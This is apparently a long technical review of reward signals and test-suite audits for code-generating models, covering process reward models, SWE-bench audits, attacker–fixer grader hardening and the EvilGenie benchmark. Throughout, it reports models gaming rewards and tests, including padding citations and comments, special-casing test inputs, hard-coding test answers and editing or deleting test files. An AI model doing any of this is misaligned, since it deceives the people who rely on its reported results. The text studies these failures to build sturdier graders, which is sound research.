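VeRPO gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, on the assumption that these tests are difficult. But few programs pass a test whose expected result is wrong, so a program that happened to match the wrong result would get an unusually large reward. This matters less when researchers have checked the problems beforehand, as they had here.

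### Learning to follow wrong results

Training on run-time results can also teach a model to rely on them too much. Chen and colleagues tested this on 184 problems by swapping the expected outputs of two visible tests, so that a correct program would fail both. At each turn, the model received one failing test and could revise its code. If its program was already correct, it should have left the code unchanged.

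The researchers counted the turns in which a model changed its program to pass a wrong test while still passing all the correct visible ones. For Qwen3 8B, the count rose from 229 before training to 855 after ordinary fine-tuning and COBALT. In 435 of the 855, the model had special-cased the wrong test's input, up from 73 before training. In most of the other cases, the program had shifted towards solving a different problem, or the model had altered its logic to fit the test. GPT-5 sorted the cases into these categories, and its choices matched the researchers' on 47 of the 50 cases they had sorted by hand.

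Adding training examples with wrong test results reduced the count to 85. The share of correct programs then rose to 50.5% after eight revisions, whereas without those examples it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. However, the model did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had become too cautious about feedback on difficult problems, even when the feedback was correct.

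### Learned rewards for each line

A partial-credit scale still gives one score to the whole program. To reward individual lines, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, trained a process reward model, a second model that scores a program as it is written. They made its training examples by cutting a program off after some line and having the code-writing model complete it 20 times. They labelled the beginning +1 if any completion passed all the tests, and −1 otherwise.

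A binary search finds the line where the label changes. For a five-line program, it tests the first three lines. If they can be completed successfully, it tests the first four, and otherwise it tests fewer. A thirty-line program needs at most five checks of 20 completions each, or 100 completions, instead of 600 for checking every line.

The sealor in *Generative Compilation* checks whether any continuation of a fragment would compile. Dai and colleagues' label indicates whether any continuation would pass the tests, but they estimate this from samples. If the model can complete a good beginning only 5% of the time, all 20 attempts fail 36% of the time, and the beginning gets the wrong label. The label does not prescribe a method, so it would accept both the ascending and the descending sort in the median example. It would also accept the single bubble-sort pass of program B if the model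 could still repair the mistake by adding a proper sort afterwards.

These labels can include false positives, because an incorrect completion counts as a success if it passes an incomplete test suite. Many programs that passed MBPP's tests failed those in its larger version. This casts doubt, for small suites, on Dai and colleagues' view that incorrect code is unlikely to pass all of a problem's tests.

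The process reward model can supply a reward at the end of each line, and it can serve as the starting point for the value network, the part of some reinforcement learning algorithms that estimates the final reward from the text so far. The table shows the results on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench for two models of about 7 billion parameters.

| Use of the process reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
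|---|---|---|
| None (binary reward only) | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Reward for each line | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Starting point for the value network | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

The line rewards alone added about one point. For Qwen, most of the improvement came from the better starting point, which changes how the algorithm learns but not what it rewards. The gains were mostly in answers longer than 100 tokens. For shorter answers, the effect was neutral or slightly negative, which is broadly consistent with the evidence on Java bugs.

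The choice of training examples mattered more than the use of line rewards. With all the labelled programs, Doubao-Lite reached only 26.9%, below the 28.2% it reached without a process reward model. Two other selections gave 26.9% and 27.8%. The only selection that did better than the binary reward consisted of failed programs whose beginnings the model could complete correctly. Those programs show where a mistake begins, whereas a set of uniformly good or bad programs mostly lets the reward model memorise which problems are easy.

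### How models collected the line rewards

The models also found ways to earn line rewards without improving their code. At first, Dai and colleagues added up the rewards for all lines, and the models responded by writing extra lines. The researchers then divided the total by the number of lines.

Models could still raise their average score by adding comments, which are easier to write than correct code. If four lines of code score 0.2 each, adding four comments that score 0.9 each raises the average from 0.2 to 0.55. Dai and colleagues labelled comments 0 so that they would no longer raise the average of a good program. But comments still raise the average of a bad one. Adding four comments at 0 to four lines at −0.8 raises the average from −0.8 to −0.4. Dai and colleagues do not report whether models exploited this.

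As a further safeguard, the line rewards count for a quarter of their value in a program that fails the tests and a fortieth in one that passes. A failing program can therefore earn at most about 0.25, compared with roughly 1 for a passing one. In SecureCodeRL, a program that passes no tests can earn up to 0.6.

Other researchers have changed how steps are labeled. In *PRLCoder* (2025), a teacher model alters or rewrites lines of existing programs, and the labels come from compiling and running the altered versions. This avoids completing each partial program many times, but the altered lines may not resemble the trained model's mistakes. A 2025 paper in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, reported that a reward model for code was no better than random rewards when trained the way reward models for mathematics usually are. Together with the results on data selection,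 this suggests that completing a partial program and checking the final answer does not necessarily produce useful labels for code.

*Outcome Refining Process Supervision* (2025) avoids training a process reward model. The language model revises whole programs along several lines of reasoning, and the results of running them help decide which to continue. Each step produces a program that can be tested, so there is no need to judge code fragments. The method uses these results to guide a search during generation rather than as a training reward, so it belongs with the selection methods and, like them, depends on the tests.

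### Rewards computed from execution

Some tasks supply a target for every step, so they do not need a learned judge. *IR4RL* (2026) trains models on drawing programs and rewards each step for how much it improves the partial drawing.

Suppose a drawing's similarity to the target goes from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.2, then to 0.7. If the reward for each step is the change in similarity, the rewards are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5. They add up to 0.7, the similarity of the finished drawing, so detours earn nothing extra. This works like potential-based shaping, except that the final score is kept because it measures the result itself.

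Few programming tasks have a target that intermediate results can be compared with. Unlike a half-finished picture, which can resemble the finished one, a half-finished median function produces no partial median to compare with the right answer.

*MIMIC* (2026) rewards a model for matching checkpoints in the text of its reasoning instead of in code. The model's average on general benchmarks was 65.2, compared with 63.8 with a binary reward, but its average on coding benchmarks was 47.5, compared with 48.0. The coding difference is small, but it gives no reason to expect that a process reward that helps elsewhere will also help with programs.

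### What happens when the true process score is known

In all these experiments, the researchers could check whether the final programs passed more tests, but not whether each step deserved its reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the true score for a piece of reasoning can be computed exactly. The task concerns access policies (the rules a computer system uses to allow or block requests), not general programming.

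Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, which give 124,416 combinations. A model receives a decision and has to name the features that caused it. The researchers can run the policy on every combination, so they can find every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does if any feature is removed from the set. If a policy blocks guests from deleting files, the role and the tool may form such a set.

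The true score combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall R, the largest share of any one minimal reason that the model cited:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

There are also deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

One of the imperfect rewards measured only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so extra features never lowered the score. In one late answer, the model cited eight features when three were enough. If those three are the only relevant ones, recall is 1 and precision is 3/8, so the true score is 0.55 before deductions, while the imperfect reward gives full marks. The word "hacked" in the title refers to this padding, which resembles the extra lines and comments in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

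All runs started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, which had a true score of 0.731, and lasted 150 training steps. The final scores come from 96 held-out examples from policies not used in training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Reward used in training | Final true score | Features cited, from start to end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
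| Whether the cited features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Whether the decision is right | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Exact score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Exact score for a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| A language model's judgement of the citations | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

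In the first run that rewarded sufficiency, the imperfect reward ended at 0.940 on the held-out examples while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Someone watching only the training reward would have thought the model was nearly perfect. The answers shrank from 65 words to 57 while citing more features, so a length limit would not have caught the padding.

Rewarding only the decision failed for a different reason. The model already stated the right decision almost every time, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no signal. The binary test reward has the same flaw on easy problems. Rewarding only the decision also left the reasons slightly worse than at the start.

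Some inaccurate rewards did no measurable harm. A policy with a missing rule gives many answers the wrong score but mostly keeps them in the right order, and GRPO-style training depends on comparisons within a group. SecureCodeRL's scale also puts individual programs in a sensible order, with nonsense output below a full pass, but it can still favour the wrong strategy. Training averages the reward over successes and failures, so the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order.

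Arunkumar and colleagues propose checking a reward before training with it. They wrote answers of known quality, some accurate and some padded or wrong, and measured how often a reward scored the worse of two answers higher, counting ties as half. The sufficiency reward did so 20.8% of the time, and the reward for the right decision 50.4%, no better than chance. They also recorded whether each reward tended to score answers too high or too low. In their first set of runs, the same rate of errors did about 2.3 times as much damage when the reward scored answers too high as when it scored them too low. Overrating bad answers encourages the model to produce them, while underrating good answers mostly wastes training.

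The size of the effect was harder to reproduce. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, training on sufficiency always ended with a lower true score than training on the exact score, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The difference was more than twice its standard error in seven of the ten runs. The researchers tested several possible causes, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for the larger original difference.

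General programming has no equivalent exact score, because a program usually has too many possible inputs to run them all and correct programs need not share any intermediate steps. Even with access policies, the score could mislead. When Arunkumar and colleagues tried their models on real policies, the one trained on sufficiency still cited nearly every feature. Its precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest, but its recall was 0.965 and its F₁ of 0.779 was the highest.

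## Audits of test suites and trials of repairs

Every score described so far depends on a test suite, so researchers have also audited those suites. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, an early audit from 2023, examined HumanEval using a system called EvalPlus. EvalPlus has a language model write some inputs for each function, then makes many more through small changes that preserve the data type, such as replacing one number in a list. It runs the reference solution on each input to get the expected result. In the median example, changing the last element of [5, 2, 1, 3, 4] to 0 would expose program B, which returns 3 instead of 2. EvalPlus gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, and models' scores fell by up to 28.9%.

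This method suits short functions, whose inputs a script can vary freely. Many current benchmarks use tasks from large code repositories, where a test may first have to set up a database or a web server. For these tasks, researchers use language models to look for gaps in the test suites.

### Attacking the tests

Each task in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of this kind, comes from a real bug fix in an open-source project. The model gets the code from before the fix and the bug report, called the issue, and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader runs the tests that the developers added with their own fix, along with older tests. The developers' fix is the reference solution. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which software engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024.

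Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many tasks accept a wrong patch by having a model try to write one. The first model, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the solution it must not return. It could propose up to three patches for each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Rajan ran 127 of its patches, and 25 passed.

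A patch that passes may be correct, even if the model was trying to cheat. Five of the 25 passing patches matched the reference fix except for trivial changes, if any. For the other 20, a second model wrote probes, scripts that call the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran each probe on the reference fix and on the patches. Eighteen patches gave a different result from the reference fix on at least one input. They belonged to 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gave 28.6% because it also counted three tasks whose only passing patches matched the reference fix.

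Some of these patches are clear cases of gaming. One checks which functions are running and applies the fix only if it finds the names of two test functions. Another should return whatever binary data it receives, but always returns the text that the test checks for.

Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference fix and three times without it. The table shows the share of tasks in which a patch with different behavior passed the tests. The last column counts only differences on inputs described in the issue.

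| Attacker | Any input | Input described in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests are the same in every row. No finite suite can fully test a program that accepts unlimited inputs, so probably close to 100% of tasks have a gap in their tests. An attack measures how often a particular attacker finds one. More attempts also raise the rate. Each of the three runs with the excerpt succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks, but together they succeeded on 35 different tasks.

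The excerpt matters because it shows the attacker what to avoid. With it, 6 of 141 passing patches were the reference fix, compared with 28 of 91 without it. Rajan suggests that the shortest passing patch is often the real fix, or that the model had memorised the fixes. A model in training doesn't normally see the reference fix, so 32.0% is the more relevant figure for training, although this attacker still saw the tests. All 49 tasks come from two projects, so the rates may differ for the rest of the benchmark.

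Such holes might be raising models' scores. Across 134 public sets of results, models' pass rate was about 29 points higher on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could cheat on than on other tasks with the same difficulty rating. But an attacker can cheat only on a task it can pass, and the gap was almost as large, 27 points, for the 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 passed, whether its patch was right or wrong. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy the tasks are to pass. When Rajan combined three attack runs and compared only passable tasks, a modest effect of the holes remained.

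### Different from the reference, or wrong

A patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be correct. In one task, a function that checks whether an installed library is recent enough crashes on the version "1.14dev". One of the attacker's patches returns True whenever "dev" appears in the version, without comparing anything, so it is plainly wrong. Another removes "dev" from the end before comparing, which fixes the reported case, but the function still crashes on "1.14rc1", which the reference fix handles. Whether this second patch is wrong depends on how much the issue asked for. Rajan read the patches by hand and found one that was clearly a hack in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%).

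Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, describe the problem with three sets of behavior. B(T) is what the tests check, B(P) is what the task description requires, and B(G) is everything the reference solution does. If the task is well formed,

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

A false positive fails on behavior in B(P) but outside B(T), which the description requires but no test checks. A difference from the reference outside B(P) does not count against a program. In the median example, the task specifies a list with an odd number of elements. Suppose programs A and D both sort the list and, when its length is even, return the element just past the halfway point. On [1, 2, 3, 4], A sorts in ascending order and returns 3, while D sorts in descending order and returns 2. If A is the reference, a probe with this input reports a difference even though D meets every requirement of the task.

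Rajan examined 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent working on a task) that their creators had used to train a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The creators had kept only trajectories whose final patch passed the tests. In these tasks, the developers' fix is the reversal of a bug that the creators had inserted. Rajan excluded patches identical to that fix and probed one remaining patch per task in 12 repositories.

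| Finding | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probe gave a result | 873 | 100% |
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Of the 169, the reviewer judged 91 harmless and 18 unclear. In some of the harmless cases, only the order or format of the output differed. In 15 of them, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. One wrong fix makes an exception for the exact path in the test, and another loads only 400 of the 589 components it should.

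The reviewer was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. A second model reviewed the same 169 cases without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes that the first had judged wrong and added 32 more, so the share of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both reviews must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. A fresh instance of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed a random 40 cases, also without seeing the earlier verdicts, and mostly agreed with both. No person labelled any of these cases, and all the reviewers belong to one model family, which also wrote the probes, so they may make the same mistakes.

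The reviewers could dismiss a difference that a probe had found but could not add one that it had missed, so the true share could be higher. Leaving out the patches identical to the reference inflates the measured share, but only slightly, since these made up only about 7% of the patches that Rajan could extract. Two other public training sets gave lower figures, 5.4% of 485 trajectories and 2.3% of 384.

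### Writing tests for one program at a time

TestJack, the system that Yao and colleagues built, starts from a program that has already passed. A language-model agent divides the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the existing tests cover. It then reads the program, looks for requirements the program may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. A test counts against the program only if it meets three conditions:

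- It checks something the description requires.
- The reference solution passes it.
- The program fails it.

Running the test shows whether the last two conditions hold. To check the first, a second agent compares the test with the description and rejects the test if it requires anything the description doesn't specify.

Yao and colleagues applied TestJack to 4,487 passing results from recent models on five benchmarks. It refuted 34.4% of them. Counting those as failures would lower the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

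| Benchmark | Passing trials | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounts for four-fifths of the refuted trials. DeepSWE is a set of 113 tasks that its creators wrote from scratch, with tests intended to accept any correct solution. On the other four benchmarks combined, TestJack refuted 18.6% of trials.

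Requirements that the description only implies are the hardest to judge. TestJack counts skipping such a requirement against a program unless more than half of the models skip it, in which case it treats the description as at fault. The verdict on one program can therefore depend on what other models did. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may also skip a clear requirement because meeting it earns no credit in the tests.

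Rajan found a much lower rate of confirmed faults on a later version of DeepSWE. Of 1,344 passing patches from five high-scoring models, 542 (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement that the description states. Two models screened these differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter model review confirmed only 12 of those (0.9% of all the passing patches), judged 20 harmless and left 15 unresolved. Rajan calls the result a lower bound and points out that the models, the trials and the rule for confirming a fault all differ from TestJack's. The gap is still almost fiftyfold. Since 40% of the patches differed on a stated requirement, much of the gap may come from how strictly each method decides that a difference is a fault. Having people label a sample of disputed patches would help to settle this.

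Tests aimed at a particular program find more than tests written in advance. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, Yao and colleagues compared TestJack with SWE-ABS, which strengthens a suite before any model has attempted the task. SWE-ABS caught 9.9% of the trials that TestJack refuted. TestJack's own analysis of each task, done without looking at any program, caught 13.4%. These percentages take TestJack's full audit as the standard, so they measure how much the methods overlap, not how often either is right.

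### Tests that reject correct code

Audits of passing programs can't find correct programs that failed the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that started from failures. It covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks.

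In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so any solution without a function of that name fails before the first check. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. For example, one developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

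The 59.4% applies only to 138 hard tasks, so it represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The overall share is higher if some of the other 362 tasks are also faulty. But models often solved those tasks, so their tests are less likely to reject nearly every correct solution.

Faulty tests of this kind can also make a pass misleading. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. A pass on such a task is better evidence that the model has seen the fix than that it can work one out.

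OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark of larger changes. Its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, tasks taken from real projects were often too strict, too vague or misleading, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The 30% therefore includes tasks with vague descriptions as well as tasks whose tests reject correct code.

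A benchmark can both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Stricter tests reduce the first error but can increase the second. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, and the tests accept all of those and a quarter of the wrong ones. The model scores 62.5%, and 80% of the passing programs are correct. If stricter tests accept only 5% of the wrong programs but also reject 30% of the correct ones, a pass becomes better evidence of correctness, since 93% of passing programs are correct. But the score drops to 37.5%, so it is now 12.5 percentage points below the true 50% instead of 12.5 above.

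A cheaper version of TestJack fully audits up to three programs per task, then runs each test that exposed a fault on every other program for the same task. This cut the cost by 84.6% and recovered 72.4% of the full audit's refutations. But it refuted 1,863 trials, compared with 1,265 in the full audit, and only 49.2% of its refutations were also in the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. If one test relies on a doubtful reading of the task, the cheaper version applies that reading to every program.

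### Running a new test on the reference first

A model that repairs a test suite can get the expected result wrong, so a new test needs to run on both the reference solution and the wrong program it is meant to catch. Here are four possible new tests for the median task, meant to catch program B:

| New test | Reference | Program B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 2, 1] gives 2 | passes | fails | Catches B |
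| [1, 2, 3] gives 2 | passes | passes | None on B |
| [3, 2, 1] gives 3 | fails | fails | Rejects B and every correct program |
| [3, 2, 1] gives 1 | fails | passes | Accepts B and rejects every correct program |

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches that the attack had found. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed, so a benchmark that adopted them would reject its own reference solutions. Rajan examined six of the failing tests and found a concrete mistake in each. One asserted that a function decodes special characters in web pages, when its documented purpose is to encode them.

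A language model's verdicts on the tests were not a reliable substitute for running them. In a trial without the check on the reference, a language-model judge classified 24 tests as blocking a wrong patch. Running them gave a clear result for 19, of which 5 blocked the patch and 14 failed on the reference. The judge classified 7 of 8 faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The June version of the paper based its figure of 9 of 11 tasks repaired on such verdicts.

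First running each test on the reference removed the tests that reject correct code, but not those that catch no errors. In three trials with this check, 42 of the tests the judge approved could be checked by execution, and both the reference and the wrong patch passed 16 of them. Running the tests on the wrong patch would have exposed those 16. The trials were small, and Rajan found that a software mistake had made them target regenerated patches, nearly all different from the ones confirmed to pass, so they can't show how many tasks the method repairs. When Rajan later applied both checks to the training trajectories, 290 of 324 wrong fixes got a test that they fail and the reference passes.

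Even a test that passes both checks can be unfair. In the median example, the reference, A, passes the test "[1, 2, 3, 4] gives 3", but D fails it because of its answer to an input the task rules out. If the reference itself lacks something the description requires, it will fail a good test for that requirement, and the check will discard the test. One remedy is to have someone solve the task from the description alone and see whether the solution passes the new tests.

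### Loops of attack and repair

One repair often leaves other ways to cheat, so some systems alternate between attacking a grader and repairing it. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tried this on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Their system first moves the grader into a separate environment and copies only the agent's output files into it, so the agent can no longer alter the grader directly. It then repeats the following steps up to 15 times:

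1. An attacker reads the grader's code and tries to get full marks without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the grader or the list of files that the system copies.
3. A reviewer checks that the change has not weakened the tests or altered the task.
4. The new grader has to accept a collection of earlier correct solutions.
5. A fresh agent, which has seen neither the grader nor a solution, has to solve the task and pass.

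The attacker and fixer used GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model. Zeng and colleagues then had stronger models attack 102 of the repaired tasks, three times each. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded. A model judge confirmed each success as cheating.

| What the attacker could see | Original grader | Separate grader | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
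| The task and a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The task and the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader accounts for about two-thirds of the fall from 69.9% to 12.1%, before any repair to the tests. Moving it did almost nothing against an attacker who could read the grader's code. The loop helped more, but that attacker still succeeded in most attempts. The bottom row may be the most relevant to training, because the verdicts gradually reveal what the grader checks.

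Honest attempts passed 91.2% of the time after the loop, compared with 93.1% before. The checks in steps 3 to 5 kept that rate from falling further. When Zeng and colleagues removed them, the fixer made cheating slightly harder by rejecting many correct solutions. The attacker who could read the code succeeded 57.5% of the time instead of 63.1%, but honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time.

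Step 5 caught a fault that step 4 missed. In one task, a repaired grader accepted all 11 earlier solutions, but a fresh agent then wrote a correct solution that needed a file the system no longer copied. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer restored the file. Checking a grader against the reference alone, or even a dozen known solutions, can miss faults that affect other correct programs.

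Other loops have given similar results. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its loop cut a stronger attacker's success rate on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks from 39.2% to 16.7%. It also notes that a loop can repair only the exploits its own attacker finds. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks.

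### A benchmark that engineers repaired

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised all of SWE-bench Pro with much more human work. They repaired 391 of its 731 public tasks and discarded 89. Language models and a human auditor flagged 200 tasks as suspect, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging them, about two hours per task. Most of the other repairs came from a later review of the whole set, so the full revision probably took longer. The table sorts the 480 repaired or discarded tasks by their main defect.

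| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away tests or solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading setup | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

About half of the 480 tasks had faults in the grading setup. Most of those could be fixed by changing the scripts or lists that decide which tests run, without changing the tests themselves.

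When tests had unstated requirements, the engineers changed the instructions rather than the tests. This avoids rejecting correct programs without weakening the tests. In one task, two models reported an application's name as "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample". The engineers added a sentence saying that the program should remove the ".app" ending. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then had to solve the task from the new text and pass the hidden tests.

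The engineers discarded 33 tasks that accepted wrong programs instead of writing new tests for them, and repaired one other by adding a single check. The process was also poorly suited to finding such tasks. One of the two audits behind the 200 flags compared the instructions, tests and reference fix without running anything. The other looked for faulty tasks among failed runs, which can reveal a test that rejects correct code but not one that accepts wrong code.

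Rajan attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, once with only the information an agent would have and once with the hidden tests as well. A wrong patch passed in 23 of them. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it failed an extra test that the reference passed. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries, but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another 35 tasks, a patch passed but the probes did not show whether it was correct, so the real number may be higher than 23.

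The 23% measures how often an attack can get a wrong patch past the tests, not how often models submit wrong patches. On DeepSWE, the same kind of attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8%), while Rajan's strictest review found 0.9% of ordinary passing patches to be wrong. Training models on the tests could bring the two rates closer.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a grader is sound. Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific results such as fitted values and reconstructed maps. An agent spent up to an hour per task trying to cheat and failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then damaged the reference solutions' outputs for 40 tasks in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even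 when every location in the table was missing.

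## Experiments with visible and hidden tests

Researchers can also measure how closely a system fits its programs to particular tests. They let it work against visible tests, score the result on hidden ones, and calculate the gap by subtracting the hidden pass rate from the visible pass rate.

In the median example, suppose the hidden tests are random orderings of the numbers 1 to 5. Programs A and D pass every test, so their gap is zero. Program C, the lookup table, passes both visible tests but almost none of the hidden ones, a gap of nearly 100 points. Program B, which contains an honest mistake, passes 30% of the hidden tests, a gap of 70 points. The gap shows that B and C are faulty, but not which of them is gaming the tests. A program that fails every test also has a gap of zero, so a small gap is a good sign only if the visible score is high.

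### Program repair before language models

GenProg, a system for repairing C programs, changes a faulty program at random by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same program. It keeps and recombines the versions that pass more tests. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the 414 patches behind that figure:

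| Check | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Right output on every original test | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Most of the reported patches failed the original tests, and GenProg had accepted them because of faults in the grading scripts. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with the success code. For the PHP language, the test script was written in PHP and GenProg ran it on the patched version, so a patch that broke PHP badly enough could make the script report success.

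Of the 110 patches that passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting a piece of the program or making it stop early. In a typical case, one test exposed a safety check that fired when it shouldn't, and no test required the check to fire, so the program passed every test once the check was deleted. In libtiff, such a deletion brought back a security hole from an earlier version. GenProg made random changes and selected among them by test results, so it kept these deletions without being designed to exploit the tests. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It did slightly better than GenProg, with passing patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3.

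When GenProg was rerun with repaired scripts and new tests that exposed its wrong patches, it found 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After tests were added to expose those as well, it found none. Another repair system could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could construct only three of those patches. Better tests can reject a wrong patch, but they don't help a system find a correct patch that it can't construct. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) similarly reports that, for 224 Java bugs, extra tests changed the patches but were not effective at turning wrong ones into correct ones.

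Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the gap directly in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year as Qi and colleagues' paper. They used 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six small assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the task description, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to cover every branch of a reference solution.

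GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, used the instructor's tests to repair programs. Their patches passed all of those tests by definition, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the hidden suite. The averages were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. Patches were better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. When a program already passed most of the tests, a repair was more likely to break something in the hidden suite than to fix it.

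The students' own corrections overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than the students. The students learned only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, not what the tests were, so they could not have copied the answers into their programs. A gap between visible and hidden test results can therefore appear without gaming. The programs were about twenty lines long and the tools are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Le, Thung and colleagues found overfitting beyond random search, in semantics-based repair, which analyses the program to work out what the new code has to do.

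### Holding back part of the suite

Unlike GenProg, a language-model agent can deliberately read the tests, edit them, and write code for particular inputs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first published in November 2025, made all three easy. It gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, with ten minutes for each and a folder containing the problem statement, a solution file, the visible tests and the script that runs them. The researchers held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents. They also recorded changes to the test files and had language models judge the final code. A person reviewed the cases that these methods flagged.

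The table shows the results for the 145 problems with sound tests.

| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Test answers written into the code | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Test file changed | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Test file deleted | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

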